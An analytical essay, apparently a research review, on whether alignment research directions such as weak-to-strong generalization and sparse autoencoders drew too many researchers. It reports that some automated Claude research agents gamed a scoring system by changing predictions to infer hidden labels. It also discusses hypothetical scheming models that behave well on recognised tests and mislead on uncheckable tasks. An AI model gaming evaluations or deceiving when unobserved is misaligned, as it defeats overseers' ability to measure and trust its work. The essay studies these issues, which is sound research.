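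The student's learning is therefore limited by the number of examples that contain both an easy clue and a hard one. If there are very few, it may even get worse at easy cases. As their number grows, the student improves dramatically and eventually does almost as well as one trained on correct answers. Shin, Cooper and Sala recommend focusing on finding such data rather than on improving training algorithms. For alignment, this would mean finding tasks that people can judge correctly but that share features with the tasks they can't judge. It isn't clear how many such tasks there would be for a superhuman system.

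Two theoretical papers from 2026 place more emphasis on what the student learned in pre-training. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied small two-layer networks. In their model, pre-training narrows the student's search for a relevant feature, and the teacher's labels help it find the exact one. If pre-training has narrowed the search from 10,000 dimensions to 100, the number of examples needed is on the order of 100 to the power of 1.5, or 1,000, regardless of the other 9,900 dimensions. They also proved that the student keeps its other skills, while standard fine-tuning makes it forget skills that resemble the new one. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

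Yao and colleagues found that pre-training also mattered in partly trained language models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. Models from early in pre-training failed to beat their teachers, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pre-training continued. In the researchers' theory, the student then improves until the teacher's consistent errors limit it. Other theorists have shown that a student can beat its teacher without pre-training in some settings, so the effect probably has more than one cause.

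The original paper warned that a superhuman system may have seen no examples of superhuman work. This problem is more serious if weak labels mainly draw out what a model has already learned. The system might still have learned the relevant concepts in some other way, but these experiments can't show that.

### Where weak supervision fails

One way to improve on training with a weak teacher's labels is to have the strong model refine them first. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* explains why this may not be enough. Its theory assumes that a language model has several ways of responding, and that alignment changes how often it uses each one. The teacher's labels are imperfect evidence of which way people prefer, so the strong model still gives some weight to the wrong ways of responding, however many labels it is given. Training directly on the weak labels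 also leaves an error that more data can't remove.

The paper describes a procedure that would eventually find the right answer. The procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, so the paper includes it mainly to show that there is room for improvement. In a test on school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers.

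A student can also do well on average and still fail where its teacher is least able to notice. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) found that strong models' bad behavior was concentrated in areas they knew about and their teachers didn't. The problem got worse as the gap in capability grew, which is a bad sign for supervising superhuman systems.

Osooli and colleagues measured a similar quantity they call blind-spot deception, the share of a student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong and the teacher is unsure. With a margin of 0.1, for example, the student must score the correct answer below 0.4 while the teacher scores it between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers tested four combinations of supervised and reinforcement learning on two sets of human preferences. Of the statistics they examined, the variance of the strong model's predictions was most closely associated with these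 errors, so it might serve as an early warning.

"Deception" is a misleading name for this measure, because an overconfident student can score highly without trying to fool anyone. The score can also rise as a student improves, if it makes fewer ordinary mistakes but just as many in blind spots. Even so, findings like these count in favor of the surge. They show why developers shouldn't rely on average accuracy, and one reason to have many people working in one direction is that some of them will find where a promising method fails.

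Progress on methods was less impressive for a long time. *Trust Functions* (2026) still described a persistent gap between weakly supervised students and those trained on correct answers, and proposed to close nearly all of it by learning when to trust the teacher. Three months later, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) said that weak supervision typically recovers only part of the gap.

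Some of the newer work is useful mainly for making models more capable. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a large model learned mathematics from a small specialist model, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 38.9 to 56.5. An existing training method raised it to 54.4, so most of the gain didn't require the new method. AI companies may well want such methods, but OpenAI set up the Superalignment grants to make superhuman AI safe.

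### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

All of these results could be correct and still help little with supervising superhuman AI if a small language model is too unlike a human supervisor. The teacher in a typical weak-to-strong experiment just supplies labels, while a person can spend an hour on a question, look things up or admit that she can't judge. People also make different mistakes, and Burns and colleagues warned that these may be easier for future models to imitate.

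Scheming models, which deliberately hide their real goals from their developers, are a harder problem. Researchers test weak-to-strong methods on tasks where they have held back the correct answers. A scheming model could perform well whenever it recognized such a test, then mislead people on tasks that nobody can check. Soon after the original paper came out, Ansh wrote in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that it was unclear how anyone could become confident that the methods would work on scheming models, but didn't consider this problem fatal.

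One possible test is to have a red team make copies of the model that try to sabotage a method, and see whether the method still works. Ansh thinks this would be too harsh on some methods. If a method reads the model's internal representations, the red team would need to be able to reshape them, which a real scheming model probably couldn't do to the same extent.

A model that isn't scheming may still have learned to tell people what they want to hear, and training it on flawed human ratings could make the habit worse. Weak-to-strong methods might help with such a model, and this problem may be more common than scheming. The methods seem to have little use in other cases. If a model has neither problem, developers could simply ask it for the right answers, and if it is scheming, the experiments don't apply.

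Weak-to-strong training can also be combined with scalable oversight. Scalable oversight is meant to make the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong training is meant to help the student learn the right thing from a supervisor who is still imperfect. Ansh describes a combination in which a person could compare two answers from a model after reading the model's own critiques of them, and record which is better and how sure she is. Developers would then train the student on only the comparisons she was confident about, or use all of them and encourage the student to make confident predictions.

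When Ansh wrote, the two approaches were hard to study together. Scalable oversight needs a supervisor that can at least follow instructions. The weakest teachers in the original experiment resembled GPT-2, an early language model that falls far short of that. A more capable teacher would have been too close in ability to the best models. Studying the two approaches together has probably become easier as models have improved.

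Ansh also suggested a route that may be easier than learning from weak labels. Developers could train models in a difficult field where people can check the work, such as cryptography, and hope that what the models learn carries over to alignment research. If that is right, some of the people who studied weak teachers might have done more good by studying how well training transfers between fields.

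### What automated researchers achieved

Weak-to-strong research produced its most striking result in April 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

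Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, drawing out the student's own judgments without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, each starting from a different vague suggestion, and reached 0.97. Their work totaled about 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000.

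Wen and colleagues describe several of the agents' ideas.

| What the agents' method did | PGR |
|---|---|
| Found a true-or-false signal inside the student, relied more on labels that agreed with it, then trained the student to give the same verdict when the two answers swapped places | 0.93 |
| Estimated how often the teacher errs on different kinds of examples and combined its labels with the student's own first opinion | 0.78 |
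| Kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal picture of the data | 0.75 |
| Trained first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Relied less on labels that the student found hard to learn | 0.62 |

The comparison with people favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they were tuning old methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever version happened to fit the test questions. Some cheated, for example by changing one prediction at a time to work out the correct labels from the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team disqualified the cheating it detected.

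Results on other tasks are a better test of the methods. The agents' best method had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student model worse at coding.

The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The score improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasized this failure, but the trial covered only one method. Anthropic describes it in its summary as the agents' most effective method, while Wen and colleagues identify it in their fuller account as the one that scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect their way of getting the student model's initial judgment was too crude. The trial is therefore weak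 evidence that none of the methods would work in production, though it gives no reason to think any would.

### Missed gains or a well-chosen problem

Critics of the surge could argue that it missed easy gains. The agents cost about 9% as much as an average Superalignment grant, if OpenAI spent the whole $10 million. One of their simplest ideas was to start with the teacher's most confident labels and then use all of them. This had nearly three times the PGR of the best human-tuned method, and a graduate student could have tried it in 2024. If such gains were available all along, the direction may have had too many people proving theorems and too few trying things out, even if its total number of researchers was about right.

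That argument assumes that earlier researchers could have found the same gains and that the gains were worth having. Two people got the 0.23 from four methods in a week, and it is not the best that anyone could have done with everything in the literature. Wen and colleagues also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models. The field may not have been wrong to miss a trick that works on one pair of small models.

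The more favorable reading is that earlier researchers had supplied a problem that machines could work on. Anthropic chose it because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single score that agents could try to raise. Most alignment problems have no such score. The agents also had code for the earlier methods, and some of their ideas have clear precedents. Wen and colleagues describe "overlap density", the 0.75 method in the table, as an alien idea. Shin, Cooper and Sala had introduced a measure with the same name 16 months earlier, though the agents calculated theirs differently.

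A follow-up later in 2026 gives this reading some support. Anthropic had Claude agents work on ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and privacy violations, and their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents mostly settled on methods already popular in the literature, so without earlier research they would have had much less to build on. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used a single published technique.

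But this is a better defense of the original paper than of the surge. Burns and colleagues introduced the PGR and released their code before anyone wrote a follow-up. Later researchers contributed some of the ideas that the agents adapted, but they didn't make the problem measurable. The ten failures in Anthropic's second experiment already had public benchmarks too, so automated research could probably have started with a different problem.

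### Whether alignment could spare the researchers

Some people think alignment has so few researchers that even a large surge into weak-to-strong generalization would not be excessive. Wen and colleagues say they have far more exciting directions than people to work on them. A commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* thought the title was an exaggeration, but still put the number doing direct alignment work at only a few hundred. If the number were 300, the 2–20 people who the Shallow Review estimates worked on weak-to-strong generalization in 2025 would be 0.7% to 7% of the total.

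The need may also be growing. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing alignment research will make mistakes that people don't notice, partly because training removes the mistakes that reviewers would have caught. It names generalization and scalable oversight as the leading candidates for training agents on work that is hard to check, but says both face new difficulties.

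A shortage of alignment researchers doesn't show that the next one should work on weak-to-strong generalization. She might do more good by working on debate or tests for scheming, and her choice matters more when researchers are scarce. Still, the topic is unlikely to have received too much attention, because many of the people who wrote the theoretical papers would probably have been working on other learning theory, so their work took little away from the rest of alignment research. The loss would have been greater if the topic had drawn people away from scalable oversight or AI control, but there is no evidence that many moved.

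The surge therefore seems to have been worth the few resources it took, mainly for the theory and the negative results. Adding another person to tune training methods now helps less than it would have in 2024, because agents that cost $22 an hour can do that work. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become designing tests that agents can't game. A new researcher would probably contribute more by finding out whether a method still works when the student is deceptive, or why one failed on a production model, than by raising the PGR on another pair of small models.

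## Whether other alignment programs were followed by surges

Weak-to-strong generalization is a single case, and it is hard to interpret because OpenAI announced the grants on the same day it released an experiment that was easy to repeat. Other sponsors have used a funding call, prizes and a fellowship to promote different kinds of alignment research. If programs cause surges, the directions these sponsors promoted should have grown more than interpretability, which had little money earmarked for it.

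### A funding call for evaluations

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They look like a clear case of research following money. One public tally of AI safety funding lists no grants for evaluations before 2024 and $96.7 million by the end of 2025.

Most of that money was unrelated to a call for proposals. Government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union account for 79% of it, and the Canadian and Australian figures are the planned budgets of whole institutes over five and four years respectively. The tally is also inconsistent, because it counts £100 million for the British institute and its predecessor taskforce as field-building, although the institute tests models before companies release them. Counting that money under evaluations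 would raise that category's total to about $222 million and date its earliest funding to 2023.

The tally also leaves out most of the money from the main funding call. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, that would show how close AI agents were to doing consequential real-world work. It said almost no existing benchmark measured the extreme capabilities that some experts expected within years. It closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. The tally lists only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, less than the $1.7 million for a single grant from this call described in Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*.

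Companies and other philanthropies paid for evaluations too. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and several donors set up in late 2023, accounts for $9.2 million of the tally. But some of the 11 projects listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* aren't evaluations, such as a system for detecting biological threats. Open Philanthropy's $25 million, Schmidt Sciences' $10 million and all $9.2 million from the fund add up to about $44 million for outside researchers, less than half the tally's figure.

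Some of the research came before the funding. Open Philanthropy's call cited several sets of tests from 2023 as examples of what it wanted, including one from METR, an organization that tests AI models. The conference papers mostly came later. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations between 2019 and 2026, and reports that the topic started from almost nothing after 2022. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that only 11 of the 2,182 safety papers were on the topic.

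These counts probably miss much of the work the call funded. Silva left out workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers funded to build benchmarks would be especially likely to publish. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) draws on a wider range of work and lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on autonomy and 6 on weapons of mass destruction. It covers a single year, so it can't show when the growth began.

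Work on evaluations would probably have grown without the call. Governments held their first AI safety summit in the month the call opened, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test models. In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Many such commitments require a company to act if its model reaches a certain level of capability, so someone had to measure capabilities whether or not a philanthropist funded the work.

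The call produced tests that other people used, which is one of the better signs that a surge was worthwhile. According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a follow-up call from 2025, the British and American institutes used benchmarks from the first call to test new models before release. Some of these benchmarks soon became too easy. On one test of biology research skills, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched or beat human experts in two of five categories. Open Philanthropy concluded that the field urgently needed harder tests, so it evidently didn't think the first call had drawn too many people.

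It may have left less money for other work, though. By one outside count, evaluations received 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had listed for 2024 by about November, and its grants for other technical safety work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The list was incomplete, and the organization's own figure for the year was about $50 million, so the real fall was probably smaller. This is some evidence that a call can sharply shift a funder's own budget, but it doesn't show that researchers left other directions.

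### Two prizes

A prize can attract a lot of attention for little money. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem that Alice abandons in Wentworth's essay. ARC had recently published a report on the problem. It explained in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that for every training method it had thought of, it could describe a case where the model would give a clearly bad answer despite knowing better.

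ARC's contest received 197 proposals in about two months. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. One entrant estimated spending 20–30 hours on proposals. If every proposal took 25 hours, the contest drew nearly two and a half years of full-time work. The average prize, about $7,800, might pay someone to continue the work for a month or two, but not to change careers.

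ARC kept working on the problem, but it doesn't seem to have tracked what the other entrants did. The research direction remained fairly small. *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, in the 2025 edition of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 9 papers on extracting latent knowledge and 33 on reverse-engineering models' algorithms. The contest may not have led to any of those nine papers, since researchers could have come to the problem through ARC's report or through interpretability.

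The Inverse Scaling Prize, also held in 2022, was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organizers had early evidence that such tasks existed and wanted a more complete picture of them. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report 99 submissions over two rounds. The organizers offered up to $250,000 but awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000, because no entry met the criteria for a larger prize.

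One winning task asked models to finish a sentence that starts like a famous quotation but ends differently. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. Few of the winning results were as general as they first appeared. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven tasks improved again once models were large enough. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped or reversed the decline on all eleven.

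These results gave researchers less reason to make inverse scaling a large direction, and they arrived before many people had committed to it. A contest may therefore be a way to find out whether a topic deserves a bigger program without committing many resources. McKenzie and colleagues list 17 winning entrants as co-authors, so it would be easy to check how many kept working on the topic. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* would add eight people to follow, though some were anonymous.

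Entries can also decline while a contest is still running. The AI Alignment Prize, which accepted alignment research on any topic, ran for four rounds starting in 2017 and drew 40, 37, 12 and then 10 entries. Its organizers blamed the decline partly on a lack of prestige. The immediate effect of the three contests was a burst of short projects, but they don't rule out the possibility that prizes can start a lasting surge.

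### A fellowship

MATS might have a more lasting effect, because it trains people for months and many of them go on to jobs in the field. It aims to reduce a shortage of alignment researchers rather than the neglect of one topic, so its influence on research directions depends on how it divides places among those directions.

MATS probably caused little of the growth in conference papers on any large topic. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists it as the lead organization on 48 papers, more than any other, but those are only 2% of the safety papers in the count. Even if all 48 were about interpretability, they would make up 7% of the 657 conference papers on that topic. The 48 papers don't include those that fellows wrote later in other jobs, which could matter much more.

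The count doesn't divide the 48 papers by topic or year, so it can't show whether MATS followed fashions. Testing that would require the number of mentors, places and applicants for each topic in every cohort. The acceptance rate does suggest that applicants' interests aren't the main limit on the mix of topics. If MATS accepts 4–7% of applicants for a cohort of 100, it has roughly 1,400 to 2,500 applicants. A topic that interested only 5% of them would still attract about 70 to 125 people, far more than a few mentors could take. Some topics might have too few qualified applicants, but in general the mix should depend more on which mentors MATS accepts and how many fellows each one takes.

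Mentors could also pass a fashion on. If many fellows train in a popular direction and some return as mentors three years later, the program could offer many places in that direction after other researchers have started to leave it. A funder could similarly add places in that direction by paying for them.

The order of events would help separate these causes. If more people offered to mentor on a topic before a funder named it, MATS was probably following its mentors. If mentor offers stayed level and places increased only after new funding, the funder was the more likely cause. If the number of qualified applicants rose before mentor offers or funding did, that would suggest MATS was responding to demand.

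### Growth with little earmarked money

Interpretability is the obvious comparison because it grew a lot with little targeted funding. The same tally lists only $1.04 million in grants specifically for it. The number of preprints on mechanistic interpretability rose every year from 2021 to 2025, though their share of AI safety preprints fell and then partly recovered.

| Year | Preprints on mechanistic interpretability | Approximate share of AI safety preprints |
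|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 17% |

The direction's share of the field fell for three years, then rose in 2025, when the direction grew 2.6-fold and the field 1.7-fold. If its share had stayed at 12%, the direction would have had about 450 papers in 2025, some 200 fewer than it did. Comparing only the first and last years would miss this change, because the direction grew almost as much as the field over the whole period.

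Grants could have contributed to that jump. OpenAI's December 2023 call for Superalignment grant proposals named interpretability, and research that began in 2024 would often have appeared in 2025. Interpretability is therefore not a pure example of growth without a program. But if a third of the 50 Superalignment awards went to interpretability and each led to one paper, they would account for only about 17 of the 200 extra papers. In July 2024, Google DeepMind also released a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open models, which are interpretability tools that anyone could use for free without applying for a grant.

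The conference studies disagree about the longer trend. Silva found that interpretability and closely related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The 2020 figure is based on only 34 papers and could easily be off by 15 percentage points, but even an error that large wouldn't erase the fall. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that adversarial robustness was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Part of the difference arises because Silva excluded robustness research on narrow systems such as image classifiers, which left interpretability with a larger share of the early papers.

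*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as before. It attributes the growth to language models themselves, since people want to understand the models they use for medicine or legal work. That is plausible, but the same demand existed for other kinds of safety research, so it doesn't explain why interpretability in particular took off again in 2025.

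The figure of $1.04 million is also a poor measure of spending on interpretability, mainly because it leaves out AI companies' own research. Anthropic has published some of the best-known work in the field, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. A company that employed 20 such researchers at a total cost of $500,000 each would spend $10 million a year, almost ten times the tally's total for all years combined.

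Other money is missing too. The tally puts venture capital in a separate category, including $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability company. It can't assign general grants to a direction, even when recipients spend part of the money on interpretability, and it leaves out university salaries. So interpretability grew with few earmarked grants, but it was not short of money.

Company spending could create a fashion much as a funding call could. A well-known lab that hires interpretability researchers and publishes their work shows outsiders what it values and where they might find a job. It also supplies methods and tools, as OpenAI did for weak-to-strong generalization. If this is how interpretability grew, restricting grant programs would do little to prevent a similar surge.

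### How many cases it would take

These cases don't show that surges reliably follow programs. Work on evaluations grew after a large call, but also after governments and companies began to need it. The two topic-specific prizes drew many entries, but there are no clear signs that lasting growth followed. The MATS figures don't show which research directions the program enlarged. Interpretability produced far more papers than weak-to-strong generalization, though the same call named both and listed interpretability second. Practical demand, company research and free tools seem to predict growth at least as well as earmarked grants do.

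The way sponsors choose topics can also bias the comparison. A funder may promote a direction because early work looks promising, in which case the direction might have grown anyway. Or it may choose one that researchers have avoided for good reasons, which would make its program look ineffective. Adding more cases won't remove either bias unless the comparison includes directions with similar prospects that no sponsor promoted.

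Even with fair comparisons, alignment has too few separate directions for a study that simply counts how many gained share. Suppose 80% of promoted directions gain share over three years, compared with 40% of similar ones without a program. A study would need about 23 of each for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 97 of each if the figures were 60% and 40%. The funding tally tracks preprints in only 23 directions altogether.

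Researchers could learn more by following each direction's share year by year and comparing topics within the same call. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call is especially suitable because it starred only some of its 21 areas. If the call drew people in, the starred areas should have gained more than the others, after allowing for how fast each was already growing. The areas overlap and share many researchers, so they aren't 21 independent cases. But they had the same sponsor and deadline, which would rule out several explanations that make the other programs hard to compare.

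## How to tell early that a direction has too many researchers

It can take several years of data to see that a direction's share of the field has risen too far, and by then many people may have built careers on it. A funder that wants to slow down in time needs earlier signs. These are all indirect, because whether a direction has too many researchers depends on what the next one would have achieved in another direction, which no database records.

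### Seven possible warning signs

| Sign | What it measures | Where the data come from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new entrants | Authors with no earlier paper on the topic | Author lists | Any fast-growing direction has many |
| Applications per award | Demand for a funder's money | Funders' records | It rises when awards get larger or forms get shorter |
| Near-duplicate papers | Papers that closely resemble earlier ones | Abstracts | Useful replications look like duplicates |
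| Shrinking gains on a shared benchmark | How far each year's best method improves on the last | Published scores | The benchmark may test the wrong thing |
| Old work under a new name | Papers that continue what their authors did before the term existed | Authors' earlier papers | A useful new term can also unite scattered work |
| Fewer distinct methods | How evenly researchers divide their papers among methods | Papers sorted by method | People may have settled on what works |
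| Established researchers leaving | Experienced authors who stop publishing on the topic | Publication records | People also leave because they change jobs |

Several of these signs change as a direction grows, even if it is healthy. If a direction doubles in a year and nobody leaves, half its researchers are new. AI safety preprints grew 1.7-fold in 2025, and a direction whose workforce grew at that rate would have had at least 41% newcomers. The number of closely matching pairs of papers grows even faster. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 papers and 19,900 among 200, so doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the number of close matches even if people choose projects as they did before. Counting close matches within a random sample of 100 papers from each year corrects for this.

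*Better nanoscience through open, collaborative, and critical discussions* describes thousands of materials science articles on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, that repeated the same promises and led to little progress. Comparing abstracts finds this kind of repetition only when the articles use similar words. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. Comparing abstracts would miss many of these cases because the two groups use different vocabulary.

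The ratio of applications to awards depends heavily on the program. OpenAI had 54 applicants for each Superalignment award and the Alignment Project had about 13, but that doesn't mean OpenAI's topics were four times as crowded. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, which suggests much more interest in alignment but doesn't show which directions became more popular.

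Gains on a benchmark usually shrink as scores approach the maximum. Rises from 60% to 80% and from 90% to 95% both remove half of the remaining errors, so the share of errors removed is a fairer measure of progress than the number of points gained.

Relabeling makes a surge look larger than it is, so a funder should use evidence of relabeling to correct the other figures rather than as a warning in itself.

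### Measuring a loss of variety

Shannon entropy measures how evenly researchers divide their papers among methods. A method used in a fraction *p* of the papers contributes *p* × log₂(1/*p*), and the entropy is the sum of these contributions, in bits.

With four equally popular methods, each contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits to the entropy, for a total of 2 bits. If one method takes 70% of the papers and the other three take 10% each, the popular one contributes 0.36 bits and the others 0.33 each, so the total falls to 1.36. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally popular methods, which here falls from 4 to about 2.6. Counting methods would miss this change, since people still use all four.

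The result depends on how someone sorts the papers. Splitting the 70% method into two variants with 35% each would raise the entropy from 1.36 to 2.06 bits, even if nobody changed what they were doing. The categories therefore need to stay the same from year to year. Small samples also make a direction look narrower than it is. Twenty papers chosen at random from a direction with four equally popular methods would give about 1.9 bits on average, instead of 2.

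### The rush into sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a useful test of these signs, because a leading group publicly lost confidence in them. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, each of which mixes many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to French text, for example, and another to legal language. Training minimizes

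‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *z* is the strength of each feature. The penalty Ω(*z*) discourages the use of many features at once, and λ sets how much that matters. Nothing in this formula guarantees that the features are ones the model itself uses.

Research on sparse autoencoders grew quickly. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies, of which 1 dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to mid-October. They warn against reading these counts as a growth curve, partly because they count a 2024 preprint under 2025 if a conference published it then. Counts also depend on the database. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 23 publications from 2024 under the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science, an index of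 scholarly literature, while the search of arXiv preprints found 257.

Doubts about sparse autoencoders appeared while research on them was still growing. In 2024, researchers used them to make a model refuse more requests and found that this could damage unrelated abilities. In a workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, Nanda (2024) assessed the evidence for the technique and its biggest problems.

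A stronger warning came in February 2025, when Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues published *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested sparse autoencoders on probing, which means training a simple classifier to read information from a model's activations. Simpler methods gave similar results on several tasks where sparse autoencoders had seemed promising. In the preprint, they remarked that there had been "surprisingly few negative results" until then. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, describes how early gains repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough method to compare with.

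In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests and tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. A linear probe, which uses the whole activation, was nearly perfect. A classifier that used only one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could fit it, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoders on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

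The team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, kept them as a tool, and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. It said its own results were not enough to justify the change, but other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, removing knowledge from models, and steering their behavior. These results weren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda had worked on both the DeepMind project and Kantamneni's paper.

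### Which signs came before the decision

Before March 2025, a funder could have seen the growth in papers on sparse autoencoders and a run of similar designs. The gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK versions that researchers introduced in 2024 differ mainly in how they select which features stay active. Open Philanthropy evidently noticed some narrowing, because it asked researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders in the call for proposals it opened in February 2025.

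The shared measures of progress were misleading. Most studies judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations or how well the model worked when it used the reconstruction, and new designs could keep improving on those measures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. In the conference version of their paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. A funder that waited for gains on the usual measures to shrink before deciding that the direction had too many researchers could have waited a long time.

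Established researchers were not visibly leaving until DeepMind's announcement. The announcement came early enough to help a student choosing a topic that April, but too late for anyone who had joined in 2024. There seem to be no public data on new entrants or applications for sparse autoencoder research, so those signs can't be tested.

The most informative sign was the shortage of fair comparisons with simpler methods, which isn't among the seven. A funder could measure it by sampling recent papers and counting how many compare the favored technique with a well-tuned alternative on a task that people care about. This would show whether researchers had good evidence for choosing the direction, but not how many researchers it needs.

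### What happened next

Work on sparse autoencoders continued. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety counted 44 outputs for 2025, more than for any other interpretability topic, and its *Sparse Coding* entry estimates that 50–100 full-time researchers worked on the topic. The count doesn't show that they ignored the warnings, because it includes Kantamneni's paper and other critical work, and at least one item dates from December 2024.

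Some established researchers moved to nearby problems. Nanda and several of his DeepMind colleagues argued for a more pragmatic kind of interpretability, which uses simple tools on specific safety problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30–60 full-time researchers work on it.

Researchers also found a narrower use for the technique. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026, argue that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. This fits much of the evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of controlling which language a model answers in, where editing the activations directly scored 84.5 and editing them through a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. They recommend starting with simpler methods when the target is known. In November 2026, some researchers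 were still using sparse autoencoders to examine how models change, as in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), while others were working on replacements, as in *Beyond SAEs* (2026).

The research has also become more varied. Lamsiyah and colleagues sort their studies into eight topics. The entropy of the distribution across topics rose from 2.3 bits in 2024 to 2.8 in both 2025 and 2026, which is like going from about five equally popular topics to about seven. Some of the increase may be due to the small number of studies from 2024. Every study concerns sparse autoencoders, so we can't tell from these figures whether interpretability as a whole had narrowed to one technique.

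It is unclear whether the direction had too many researchers. Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might do poorly on probing tests. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, called the loss of interest an overcorrection. Given the negative results, too many people were probably refining the technique and too few were testing it, but nobody has estimated what those people would have achieved elsewhere. Funders may also have had little to do with the direction's growth. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the wider surge in mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, but very few grants were specifically for interpretability.

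### Why paper counts mean less in 2026

A rise in papers used to be reasonable evidence that more people were working on a topic, because each paper took months of someone's time. AI has weakened that link by making it much less work to write code, run experiments and draft text. Suppose 50 people each publish two papers a year on a topic. Two years later, ten have left and the other 40 each publish five a year with AI's help. The topic now produces 200 papers a year instead of 100, with a fifth fewer people.

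Using a direction's share of all papers corrects for AI-assisted output only if AI speeds up every direction equally. AI probably helps most where a project needs only code, public models and an automatic score, so those directions can seem to be gaining researchers when each researcher is only writing more papers. Counts of weak-to-strong papers from 2026 may overstate growth for this reason. Conferences can't easily filter out the extra papers, and some have begun to limit how many each author may submit.

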